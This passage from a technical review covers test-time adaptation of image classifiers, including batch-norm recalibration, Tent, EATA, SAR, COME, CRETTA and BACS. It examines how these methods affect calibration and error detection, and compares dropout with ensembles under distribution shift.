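Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers. For each channel (one feature that the network computes across the image), such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

After training, the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ normally stay fixed at their training values. Suppose a channel had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, and a dimmer camera lowers these to 6 and 1. With the training statistics, a typical input is normalised to −2, which the later layers rarely received in training. Recalculating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ on a batch of test inputs brings it back to 0, without labels or gradients. On the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, this step alone cut the error rate of Wang and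 colleagues' network from 40.8% to 17.3%.

This step does not reward confidence, and it can greatly improve calibration. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested it with a ResNet-50 on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. Accuracy rose from 17.9% to 33.7%, and ECE fell from 0.126 to 0.027.

However, the new statistics can be poor when the batch is small or its inputs are related. The mean of $n$ independent inputs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sigma/8$ for a batch of 64 but $\sigma/2$ for a batch of 4. If a camera films only buses for a minute, the batch mean includes the features that buses share, and subtracting it removes some of the evidence that they are buses.

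Han, Yang and Kim (2026), in *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation*, varied the mix of classes in batches of corrupted CIFAR-100 images. With recalculated batch statistics, accuracy fell from 61.4% when the classes were fairly evenly mixed to 45.6% when a few classes dominated each batch. Two methods that also update parameters, Tent and their own, lost 17 and 18 points. The similar losses suggest that the batch statistics are mainly responsible. A prediction's confidence also depends on the rest of the batch, so a supervisor might accept a scan in one batch and reject the same scan in another.

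### Tent

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds entropy minimisation to the recalculated statistics:

1. Discard the training values of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and calculate new ones from the current batch.
2. Make predictions for the batch and compute their entropy.
3. Change every $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one gradient step that reduces this entropy, leaving all other weights fixed.
4. Keep the changes and continue with the next batch.

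The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Updating all the weights instead never improved on the unadapted model. The model makes its predictions for a batch before the update, so each update helps only later batches unless the engineer runs the same batch again.

The idea relies on confident predictions being right more often, which held on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Tent reduced the error rate on CIFAR-10-C further, from 17.3% to 14.3%. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, it reduced the error rate from 49.9% with recalculated statistics alone to 44.0%.

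Tent did not improve accuracy on the newly collected test sets CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. It raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% for a network trained on MNIST digits and tested on house numbers. Lower entropy is also only weakly associated with better predictions. On CIFAR-100-C, changes in entropy and loss had a rank correlation of 0.22.

### Why minimising entropy raises confidence

With two classes, a single logit $z$ determines the output, and the first class has probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The entropy is $H = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $\log\frac{1-p}{p}$, which equals $-z$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Therefore

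$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

and a descent step of size $\eta$ gives

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\, z\,p(1-p)$$

The update does not use the true label. Since $p(1-p)$ is positive, each step moves $z$ further from zero, whether $z$ is positive or negative. From $z = 0.5$ with a step size of 1, $p$ rises from 0.62 to 0.65 after one step and to 0.92 after ten, whether the prediction is right or wrong. The update is largest near $p = 0.82$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, so it acts most on predictions that are already fairly confident.

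A step like this can never change the predicted class, so on its own it can't correct an error. Tent can correct errors because it updates parameters that all inputs share. Suppose two inputs have logits of 0.5 and −0.1, and adaptation can change only a shift added to both. If we sum the two gradients and again use a step size of 1, the first step adds 0.09 to both logits and the second adds 0.13. The logits are now 0.73 and 0.13, so the second input has changed class. Adaptation has corrected an error if the new class is right and created one if it is wrong. Either way, further steps make both predictions more confident.

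A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, and it can become less confident on some inputs even as the average entropy falls. These examples therefore show how adaptation tends to raise confidence, but they can't be used to predict what happens to any particular input. The second example also shows how a model can collapse, because it can easily make all its predictions certain by favouring one class for every input.

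### Why it helps at first and fails later

In an experiment that Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) report in *The Entropy Enigma*, most of the accuracy that a model gained from Tent didn't depend on its initial predictions being right. They adapted the model to ImageNet images with moderate noise and measured its accuracy on other images with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 12.4 percentage points. It still rose by 10.5 points when they adapted the model only to images it had initially misclassified, and by 7.9 points when they used only images whose true class wasn't among its top ten guesses.

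Press and colleagues explain it through the embeddings, the network's internal representations of the images. They adapted a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on several sets of corrupted images. In more than 98% of cases the embeddings formed tighter clusters, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. At first the clusters stayed close to the average embeddings of the training classes, so the final layer, which Tent doesn't change, could still classify them. Later they drifted away, and the further they drifted, the more accuracy fell (a correlation of −0.79).

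An operator therefore can't use falling entropy to decide when to stop adapting, and the turning point varied between datasets. A simple precaution is to restore the original weights at regular intervals, as the RDumb method does every 1,000 steps.

Press and colleagues also used RDumb to estimate accuracy without labels. They counted how many of the first 1,000 images changed predicted class during adaptation, giving more weight to images that the model had initially classified with high confidence. They then used a curve fitted on labelled data to convert this count into an accuracy. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 26.0 when using the model's average confidence as the estimate. The error rose to 21.6 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong. The method also estimates accuracy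 only for a whole dataset, so it can warn an operator that a model is failing but cannot identify which predictions are wrong.

### What happens to error detection

How hard errors are to find depends on how the predictions are ranked by confidence, so higher confidence alone doesn't hide them. In *COME*, Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024) measured this ranking during adaptation. They report the false positive rate, which here is the share of correct predictions that a supervisor would reject if its threshold caught 95% of the errors.

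As Tent adapted a model to ImageNet images with heavy artificial snow, the model's uncertainty fell quickly. The false positive rate dipped briefly and then climbed, while accuracy rose briefly and then dropped until the model collapsed. By the end, the model was extremely confident, and its confidence was a worse guide to its errors than before.

Averaged over all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent raised the accuracy of a vision transformer from 39.8% to 52.8%, but error detection got worse, with the false positive rate rising from 67.5% to 70.1%. Tent improved accuracy on most corruptions but reduced it on two, including snow, where accuracy fell from 24.5% to 10.5%. Someone who checked only the average accuracy would have missed both problems.

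### Skipping uncertain inputs

EATA (2022) and SAR (2023) try to stabilise entropy minimisation by ignoring high-entropy inputs. For a model with 1,000 classes, both set the limit at $0.4 \log 1000$, or 2.76. EATA also skips inputs whose predictions resemble those it has recently used, and it penalises changes to parameters that matter for the original data. SAR looks for parameters that keep entropy low even when changed slightly, and it resets the model when it detects a collapse.

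Tan and colleagues justify the filter with an experiment showing that low-entropy images contributed more to adaptation, while very uncertain images could reduce accuracy. Press and colleagues found that adaptation kept most of its gains when they removed images according to their entropy, so confident images may be helpful but not essential. The filter saves computation. In one test with a ResNet-50, EATA needed gradients for only about 30,000 of 50,000 images per corruption.

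Filtering by entropy does little against confident errors, because they have low entropy and pass the filter. EATA also gives such inputs more weight, from 1 at the filter's entropy cutoff to nearly 16 for a completely certain prediction, whether or not it is correct. The entropy gradient shrinks at high confidence, which partly offsets the larger weight. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the most certain inputs while running Tent on the snow images, but the model still became overconfident and collapsed.

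SAR can collapse too if nothing resets it. Zhang and colleagues ran it through the 15 corruptions one after another with the reset switched off. Accuracy fell from 50.8% on snow to 26.5% on frost, the next corruption, and to 0.1% on fog, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. Tan and colleagues ran SAR through the same sequence and report an average of 58%, probably because they left the reset on.

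### Objectives that disturb calibration less

Tan and colleagues revised EATA to keep its accuracy without its overconfidence. Their method, EATA-C, uses the stochastic depth described earlier to make a second prediction with a random part of the network, and trains this partial network to match the full one. The update raises confidence when the two predict the same class and lowers it when they don't. The table shows their results on the strongest corruptions in ImageNet-C. The transformer has no batch normalisation, so it has no entry for batch statistics.

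| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Transformer accuracy | Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 17.9% | 0.126 | 39.8% | 0.075 |
| Batch statistics only | 33.7% | 0.027 | – | – |
| Tent | 43.1% | 0.085 | 53.9% | 0.088 |
| SAR | 44.0% | 0.103 | 58.2% | 0.093 |
| EATA | 48.4% | 0.143 | 62.6% | 0.146 |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 0.057 | 66.7% | 0.051 |

For the ResNet-50, Tent was 9 points more accurate than batch statistics alone, but its ECE was three times as high. It was still better calibrated than the unadapted network, so whether Tent "harms calibration" depends on the baseline. The rows for SAR and EATA are not directly comparable with Tent's, because Tent adapted to each corruption separately, while the other two adapted to all 15 in sequence, which gave overconfidence more time to build up. EATA and EATA-C were run on the same sequence, so the large difference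 between them is more informative. However, when the full and partial networks agree on a wrong class, EATA-C's update increases confidence in that class.

COME, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives the model a way to be certain that it doesn't know. It treats the exponentials of the logits $f_k$ as evidence. With $K$ classes and $S = \sum_k e^{f_k}$, it computes a belief in each class and a separate uncertainty $u$, which add up to one:

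$$b_k = \frac{e^{f_k}-1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Logits of (10, 5) and (5, 0) give identical softmax probabilities, but $u$ is 0.00009 for the first pair and 0.013 for the second. COME minimises the entropy of the beliefs and $u$ together, so the model can also reduce its entropy by moving all its belief to $u$. In practice, a pretrained network starts with far more belief in its top class than uncertainty, so this objective alone would still push it towards the top class. COME therefore blocks the gradient from changing the length of the logit vector, so only its direction can change. In the earlier example with a single logit, this would cancel the update completely.

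The second part, holding the length fixed, accounts for most of the gain in average accuracy. With the vision transformer, it raised Tent's average from about 53% to 60.9%, while changing only the entropy objective left it at about 53%. Using both gave an average of 61.2%, but on the worst corruption it raised accuracy to 51.7%, from 25.5% with the fixed length alone. The paper also proves an upper limit on confidence for each input, but with 1,000 classes and $u$ as defined above, that limit is practically 1, so the case for COME rests on the experiments.

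COME lowered Tent's false positive rate on the strongest corruptions from 70.1% to 66.5%, only one point below the unadapted model. A supervisor that had to catch 95% of the errors would still reject two thirds of the correct predictions. On images with moderate noise and no unknown classes, COME's rate was slightly worse than Tent's (64.7% against 63.2%). When half the inputs came from unknown classes, COME's rate averaged 61.0% over five collections of such inputs, compared with 69.3% for Tent. COME seems more useful for preventing collapse and flagging unfamiliar inputs than for ranking errors among known classes.

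Other methods replace entropy with an energy computed from all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

These methods treat low energy as a sign that an input is typical of the data the model represents, so they adapt the model by lowering the energy of test inputs. This doesn't avoid overconfidence by itself. A gradient step that lowers the energy raises each logit in proportion to its class's probability, so the top class gains most. The method needs something to push in the other direction. TEA (2024) generates artificial inputs for this purpose, which is slow. CRETTA, the method of Han and colleagues, uses stored training images and minimises

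$$-\log \mathrm{sigmoid}\Bigl(\beta\bigl[(E_\theta(x_s) - E_\theta(x_t)) - (E_0(x_s) - E_0(x_t))\bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $x_t$ is a test image, $x_s$ a stored image, $E_\theta$ the energy under the adapted model and $E_0$ the energy under the original one. Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the comparison. The loss falls as the test image's energy drops relative to the stored image's, and the updates weaken as this difference grows. When Han and colleagues removed the stored images and only lowered the energy of test images, ECE on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-100-C rose from 0.080 to 0.116, worse than Tent's 0.089.

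CRETTA needs about an eighth of TEA's computation, and it can use images from a similar dataset in place of the training images. On the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, ECE was 0.055 for Tent, 0.049 for batch statistics alone, 0.042 for CRETTA and 0.038 for TEA. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, ECE was 0.027 for CRETTA, 0.049 for Tent and 0.072 for TEA.

These differences look small compared with the effect of a larger shift. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of objects. Han and colleagues trained on one style and adapted to the others. CRETTA had an ECE of 0.36 and an accuracy of 54.9%, while Tent had an ECE of 0.43 and an accuracy of 53.8%, so neither model's confidence would be safe to rely on.

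Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better error detection. TEA was the best calibrated method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C with a vision transformer, its false positive rate was 68.3%, slightly worse than the unadapted model's 67.5%.

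## Getting uncertainty estimates from adapted models

EATA-C, COME and CRETTA change how a model adapts. An engineer can also leave the adaptation method unchanged and estimate uncertainty by comparing predictions from several adapted models, from the model before and after adaptation, from random parts of the adapted model, or from altered versions of one image.

### Adapting every member of an ensemble

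Entropy minimisation tends to make each network overconfident, but networks adapted separately can still contradict each other, and their average then shows uncertainty.

Zhou and Levine (2021), in *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift*, built a method called BACS on this idea and gave it a Bayesian justification. In the usual Bayesian model of a classifier, the weights $\theta$ describe how labels depend on inputs, and separate parameters describe what the inputs look like. Unlabelled images are informative only about the second set of parameters, so they give no reason to change the weights. Zhou and Levine connect the two by assuming that test inputs mostly have clear labels, which makes weights less probable if they leave the test inputs ambiguous. With $n$ labelled training examples and $m$ unlabelled test inputs $\tilde x_j$, the log posterior is, up to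 a constant,

$$\log p(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) - \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j, \theta)\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary posterior from training. The last term contains the entropy that Tent minimises, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the model relies on the clear-label assumption.

To work without the training data, BACS summarises the first two terms with a Gaussian distribution for each weight:

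1. Train several networks from different random starts (ten in the experiments). Late in each run, record the mean $\bar\theta_w$ and variance $s_w^2$ of the values that each weight $w$ takes.
2. On the test data, start each network from its mean weights, recalculate the batch statistics, and minimise the entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the training solution:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_j H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tilde x_j, \theta)\bigr) + \beta \sum_w \frac{(\theta_w - \bar\theta_w)^2}{2 s_w^2}$$

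3. Average the probabilities of the adapted networks.

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which lets weights that varied a lot during training move further than weights that stayed nearly fixed. Because of this penalty, BACS can update all the weights, whereas Tent changes only the scales and shifts.

The clear-label assumption is reasonable for a classifier that distinguishes cars from bicycles and receives only pictures of those two classes. It fails for a scan on which radiologists would disagree, a photograph too blurred to identify, or an object of an unknown class. Entropy minimisation pushes the ensemble members towards certainty on these inputs too. If they settle on different classes, their average prediction still shows uncertainty, but they may all settle on the same one. Zhou and Levine acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold, but did not test the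 method on deliberately ambiguous inputs.

The table shows their results on the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and on all severities of ImageNet-C.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no adaptation | 59.9% | 0.249 | 41.8% | 0.064 |
| One network, batch statistics only | 82.4% | 0.120 | 51.5% | 0.171 |
| One network, Tent | 84.3% | 0.112 | 57.1% | 0.034 |
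| Ensemble, no adaptation | 61.7% | 0.168 | 46.0% | 0.073 |
| Ensemble, batch statistics only | 86.0% | 0.032 | 58.3% | 0.259 |
| Ensemble, Tent | 87.3% | 0.029 | 62.4% | 0.101 |
| BACS | 87.8% | 0.030 | 63.0% | 0.083 |

On CIFAR-10-C, an ensemble of Tent models had about a quarter of the calibration error of a single Tent model. BACS was slightly more accurate than the Tent ensemble and about as well calibrated, so the Bayesian penalty contributed little here. An ensemble that only recalculated its batch statistics already reached an ECE of 0.032, so entropy minimisation added little to calibration either. On CIFAR-100-C, that simpler ensemble was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.052 against 0.059 for the Tent ensemble and 0.065 for BACS. Entropy minimisation did improve accuracy, by one to four points.

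Running Tent for longer on a single network doesn't replace the ensemble. Adapting for five epochs instead of one raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 84.3% to 85.2%, but ECE rose from 0.112 to 0.119. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE rose from 0.228 to 0.259.

On ImageNet-C, by contrast, a single Tent model had the lowest ECE, and both batch statistics and ensembling made calibration worse, probably because the networks with recalculated statistics were underconfident. Averaging several networks' predictions can't raise their mean confidence, and here it also improved accuracy. If the networks had been overconfident, both effects would have narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but ECE rose from 0.171 to 0.259. Tent makes predictions more confident, which may have roughly cancelled the underconfidence. ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence, which mostly makes a system reject too many correct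 predictions, from overconfidence, which makes it accept errors. Batch statistics had improved calibration in the experiments of Tan and colleagues, so the effect seems to depend on the network and the severity of the shift.

In these experiments, every adapted network processed the whole test set before making its final predictions. When the networks made predictions during a single pass instead, expected calibration error on ImageNet-C rose from 0.083 to 0.150 for BACS and from 0.034 to 0.095 for Tent. On CIFAR-10-C, it stayed at 0.029 for BACS. The single-pass figures are more relevant for a system that must answer immediately.

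The penalty in BACS can also be too weak or too strong. Without it, updating all the weights reduced accuracy to almost zero on many ImageNet-C corruptions. Even with it, BACS was close to 0% accurate on the strongest contrast corruption. When Zhou and Levine adapted networks from house numbers to MNIST digits, the penalty was too strong. After ten epochs, BACS had an accuracy of 86.3% and an ECE of 0.051 with the penalty, compared with 93.0% and 0.024 without it. An unadapted ensemble was less accurate, at 79.5%, but its ECE of 0.039 was lower than that of BACS with the penalty.

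Adapting on shared batches can also cause ensemble members to make the same mistakes. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recalculated batch statistics combined with averaging over each image and its mirror image. When PACS images arrived grouped by class, this reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 22.6%. The test measured only accuracy and did not use independently trained ensembles. But if every member computes its statistics from the same unbalanced batch, their errors will probably be correlated, and the average could be confidently wrong.

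### Comparing confidence before and after adaptation

A saved copy of the original model is much cheaper than an ensemble. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, compared the original and adapted models to decide which inputs to use for adaptation. The same comparison can serve as an error score:

1. Run the input through the original model and note its predicted class $c$ and the probability $p_0(c)$.
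2. Run the input through the adapted model and note its probability for the same class, $p_a(c)$.
3. Compute the change, $p_a(c) - p_0(c)$. A fall suggests an error.

Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.60 on two images. After adaptation, the probability is 0.85 on the first image and 0.35 on the second, so the original prediction is more suspect for the second image.

Tent adapts parameters that all inputs share, so it can lower confidence on some images while raising it on others. Lee and colleagues compared the gradients of images that the model had assigned to the same class. The gradients of correctly classified images pointed in similar directions, while those of misclassified images were less aligned with them. The combined gradients of the many correctly classified images can therefore lower the model's confidence in a wrong prediction, even though the misclassified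 image's own gradient would raise it.

In a long-run test of this, Tent adapted the model to the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C one after another, and the sequence was repeated 50 times without resetting the model. The change in confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.583 for the adapted model's own confidence.

This is a large difference, but the adapted model was performing poorly by then. Tent's error rate after 50 rounds was 45.8%, compared with 18.3% for the original model. So for at least 27.5% of all images, the adapted model was wrong and the original was right. The two models chose different classes on those images, so confidence in the original class had usually fallen. Much of the score's success may therefore come from detecting errors that adaptation introduced, which restoring the original model would fix directly. A more demanding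 baseline would be the original model's confidence, which requires no extra computation once the copy is running.

The score could also flag correct predictions. When adaptation corrects an error, confidence in the original, wrong class falls too, so a system that acts on the adapted model's answer would flag the corrected prediction. The score may also miss systematic errors. If fog makes the network classify most buses as trains, the misclassified buses will reinforce each other, and confidence in "train" may rise.

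The evidence is stronger for the original purpose of stabilising adaptation. Lee and colleagues restricted Tent to inputs on which the model's confidence had not fallen and added a term that discourages the model from favouring a few classes. After 50 rounds on CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 14.1% with these changes and 45.8% without them. After a single round there was almost no difference (12.4% against 12.6%). When the stream also contained corrupted house-number digits, which belong to none of the ten classes, the changes reduced the error rate after 50 rounds from 85.2% to 15.8%.

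### Counting disagreements under dropout

Monte Carlo dropout also works on an adapted model. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) used it to estimate the model's accuracy on each batch without labels or training data.

The method relies on a link between disagreement and error. Suppose a training procedure can produce many different networks, and 80% of them classify a certain kind of image as a cat and 20% as a dog. If these shares are calibrated, 80% of the images really are cats and 20% are dogs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability, so one can estimate the error rate by counting disagreements.

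AETTA uses dropout passes in place of separately trained networks. This is a strong assumption, since Fort and colleagues found that dropout variants stay close to the original network's predictions. Calibration also fails when adaptation goes wrong. A collapsed model gives nearly every input the same class, so its dropout passes agree with it even though most predictions are wrong. AETTA therefore adds a correction:

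1. Run a batch through the adapted model (64 images in the experiments).
2. Run the batch ten more times with dropout, and compute the share $D$ of these predictions whose class differs from the full model's.
3. Average all the dropout probabilities over the batch and the passes, and compute the entropy $E$ of this average.
4. Estimate the error rate as

$$\left(\frac{E}{\log K}\right)^{-3} D$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, and smooth the estimates over successive batches.

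If the predictions spread evenly over the classes, $E$ equals $\log K$ and the correction factor is 1. If $E$ is half its maximum, the factor is 8, so a disagreement of 5% becomes an estimated error rate of 40%.

The correction assumes that the classes in a batch are reasonably balanced, because it can't distinguish a collapsed model from a batch that really contains few classes. With ten classes, a batch split evenly between cars and buses would have an $E$ of about 0.30 times the maximum, even if every prediction were right and fully confident. The correction factor would then be about 37, and a disagreement of 1% would give an estimated error rate of 37%.

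The estimates were fairly good on more balanced batches. On the strongest corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, AETTA's estimated accuracy was off by an average of 5.1 points across six adaptation methods, slightly better than the 6.4 points from using average softmax confidence as the estimate. Its advantage grew when the models adapted to all 15 corruptions in sequence, where the average error was 6.0 points for AETTA and 15.3 for softmax confidence. For Tent, which collapsed in that setting, the errors were 9.1 and 41.1 points. AETTA did worst with EATA on CIFAR-100-C, where it was off by 20.2 points. Another method, which compares the adapted model with the original on deliberately perturbed images, was off by 8.2 points there.

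Like the RDumb-based estimate described earlier, AETTA's estimate doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. One could rank the images by how many dropout passes disagree with the full model, but AETTA's correction multiplies every image's disagreement in a batch by the same number, so the ranking within a batch would be the same as with ordinary dropout. The estimate is better suited to deciding when to reset a failing model. In a test with changing corruptions, resets based on it raised Tent's accuracy by 36.8 points but lowered the accuracy of SAR, which had been stable, by 5.7 points.

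### Changing the style of an image

Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* that dropout can remove information about the object the network is supposed to recognise. Their method, SICL, instead changes an image's style, meaning properties such as brightness and contrast, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It assumes that a good prediction depends on an image's content rather than its style.

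SICL makes these changes inside the network. For each channel of the first layer's feature map $f$, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over the image, which earlier work on style transfer treats as a description of style. The procedure is then:

1. Add random noise to $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to get $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$, and rebuild the features as

$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

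2. Run the rest of the network on $f'$. Repeat this 20 times and compute the share $g_s$ of variants that keep the original class.
3. Add noise to the normalised features $(f-\mu)/\sigma$ instead, which disturbs the content, and compute the share $g_c$ that keep the original class.
4. Use $g_s(1-g_c)$ as the confidence.

A prediction that stays the same under 18 of 20 style changes and flips under 18 of 20 content changes has a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A collapsed model always outputs the same class, so its confidence is 1 × 0 = 0. The procedure resembles test-time augmentation but alters features instead of the image. It needs no gradients, but the style and content checks together add 40 passes through most of the network.

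Nam and colleagues proposed SICL because adaptation can damage calibration even when the corruption stays the same. When they used Tent to adapt a model to CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the model's calibration error tripled from its first version to its last. This result is for a single type of corruption.

Across 12 combinations of network and adaptation method on CIFAR-10-C, with one corruption at a time, the average ECE was 0.219 for temperature scaling fitted on undistorted validation images, 0.138 for dropout and 0.077 for SICL. On CIFAR-100-C, with the corruption changing continually, the averages were 0.444 for temperature scaling, 0.124 for dropout and 0.055 for SICL. But for a ResNet-50 adapted with SAR on CIFAR-10-C, a method that fits the temperature to artificial mixtures of test images had a lower ECE than SICL (0.052 against 0.075).

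These values are not directly comparable with those of Zhou and Levine, because Nam and colleagues define ECE as an average of errors computed within each batch. Small batches inflate this average, since chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy. SICL can still be compared fairly with the other methods because the same definition applies to all of them.

SICL can fail when an error has nothing to do with style. A network that mistakes one breed of dog for another may do so at any brightness, so its wrong prediction would stay the same through all the style changes. Style can also be evidence, as when the intensity and texture of tissue show a radiologist that something may be wrong, so a correct diagnosis should sometimes change when they do.

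### From calibration to ranking errors

Most of this evidence concerns calibration rather than the ranking of errors. SICL's confidence may be poorly suited to ranking because it depends on two counts out of 20, so many predictions will tie. Nam and colleagues report that SICL had the highest AUROC of the methods they compared on a model adapted with Tent, but the task was to detect inputs from unknown classes, not errors among known ones.

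A direct test would measure how well each score separates the adapted model's right predictions from its wrong ones. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) tests four scores, including softmax confidence and entropy, on 45,000 corrupted ImageNet images. However, it uses a frozen ResNet-50, so its results don't show how adaptation changes that separation.

*SoC* (2026) comes closer for vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. It adapts the text prompts to unlabelled test images and measures accuracy among predictions above several confidence thresholds. Its method was often 5 to 10 points more accurate than three other ways of adapting the prompts, but it only matched the model without adaptation. This comparison needs care because two models can have very different numbers of predictions above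 the same threshold, and the one with fewer may look more accurate for that reason alone.

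## Dropout and ensembles compared on shifted data

The common view that deep ensembles cope better with distribution shift than Monte Carlo dropout rests largely on the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues. "Better" can mean that a method predicts better on average, that its uncertainty rises as the data shift, or that it is more uncertain about its wrong predictions than its right ones. A method can do one of these without the others. For example, if a method lowered its confidence on every blurred image by the same factor, its uncertainty would rise with blur, but its errors on those images would be no easier to find.

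### How the 2019 benchmark worked

Ovadia and colleagues compared a single network's softmax confidence against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference. They also tried applying dropout or variational inference only at the last layer, which takes less computation.

The image experiments used a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet, and tested both on the 80 distortions described earlier. The text experiment used an LSTM, an older type of language network, trained to sort newsgroup posts by topic. A third type of experiment used a network trained on 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether people would click on an ad. Shift in these records was simulated by replacing each categorical feature with a random value at a set probability, and a higher probability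 meant a more severe shift.

Their main measures were accuracy, expected calibration error and the Brier score, which has a useful decomposition:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how far individual predictions depart from the overall class frequencies, and higher is better. The uncertainty term depends only on the labels, so it is the same for every method. A better-calibrated method can therefore still have a worse Brier score if its predictions are less informative.

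### Better on average

The table gives quartiles of the scores over the 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The lower quartile roughly represents mild shift and the upper quartile severe shift. Lower scores are better throughout.

| Method | CIFAR-10 Brier, lower / upper | CIFAR-10 ECE, lower / upper | ImageNet Brier, lower / upper | ImageNet ECE, lower / upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.243 / 0.747 | 0.057 / 0.288 | 0.553 / 0.914 | 0.057 / 0.164 |
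| Temperature scaling | 0.227 / 0.670 | 0.022 / 0.180 | 0.551 / 0.899 | 0.031 / 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.215 / 0.633 | 0.021 / 0.174 | 0.577 / 0.922 | 0.017 / 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.259 / 0.728 | 0.069 / 0.292 | 0.550 / 0.896 | 0.034 / 0.123 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.165 / 0.572 | 0.031 / 0.110 | 0.503 / 0.835 | 0.022 / 0.053 |

Every method got worse as the shift grew, and good calibration under mild shift didn't guarantee good calibration under severe shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartile but much worse at the upper quartile. The ensemble had the best Brier score everywhere, and its calibration advantage was largest on the harder versions.

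The results for dropout are less consistent. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently beat temperature scaling and the last-layer methods, but on ImageNet its Brier score was worse than the single network's at both quartiles. Its calibration there was better, so the worse Brier score probably reflects less informative predictions. One reason may be that ImageNet was the only dataset on which Ovadia and colleagues did not tune the methods' settings. On CIFAR-10, dropout had a clearly better Brier score than temperature scaling, but its calibration under severe shift was about the same.

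Dropout averaged 128 predictions per image and the ensemble averaged ten, so the ensemble's advantage didn't come from averaging more predictions. Both methods gained little beyond five predictions, although ensembles kept improving slightly up to 50 members.

Last-layer dropout needs less compute than full dropout, but on CIFAR-10 it was no better calibrated than a single network. On text, it was about as uncertain as full dropout on familiar topics but less uncertain on new ones. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that last-layer methods do worse than a single network on shifted images, but in their own ImageNet results last-layer dropout had a slightly better Brier score than the single network and was better calibrated. It may be worth testing on a large network, but it can't be expected to reproduce the benefits of full dropout.

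To check whether the ensemble did well simply because it had more weights, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the CIFAR-10 networks, both with and without dropout. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that a wider network can match an ensemble, but the tests differed. Doubling the filters gives a network about four times as many weights, compared with ten times as many for an ensemble of ten. Abe and colleagues compared a network four times as wide with an ensemble of only four smaller networks, and tested on newly collected photographs, which are a milder shift than heavy corruption. A moderate increase in width is therefore not enough to match the ensemble under heavier corruption, but a much larger increase might be.

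On the advertising data, ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of shift, but dropout scored better once more than 60% of the categorical features were random. Median calibration error was 0.085 for dropout, 0.097 for the single network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 for the single network with temperature scaling. In Zhou and Levine's ImageNet-C tests, ensembles of adapted networks were also less well calibrated than one adapted network.

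The methods ranked differently again on MNIST. They were about equally accurate on rotated and shifted digits, but variational inference had by far the best Brier score under strong shift, despite being the least accurate on ordinary digits. However, it was hard to train on larger problems and did very badly on the advertising data, so MNIST alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a method.

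### Uncertainty that rises with shift

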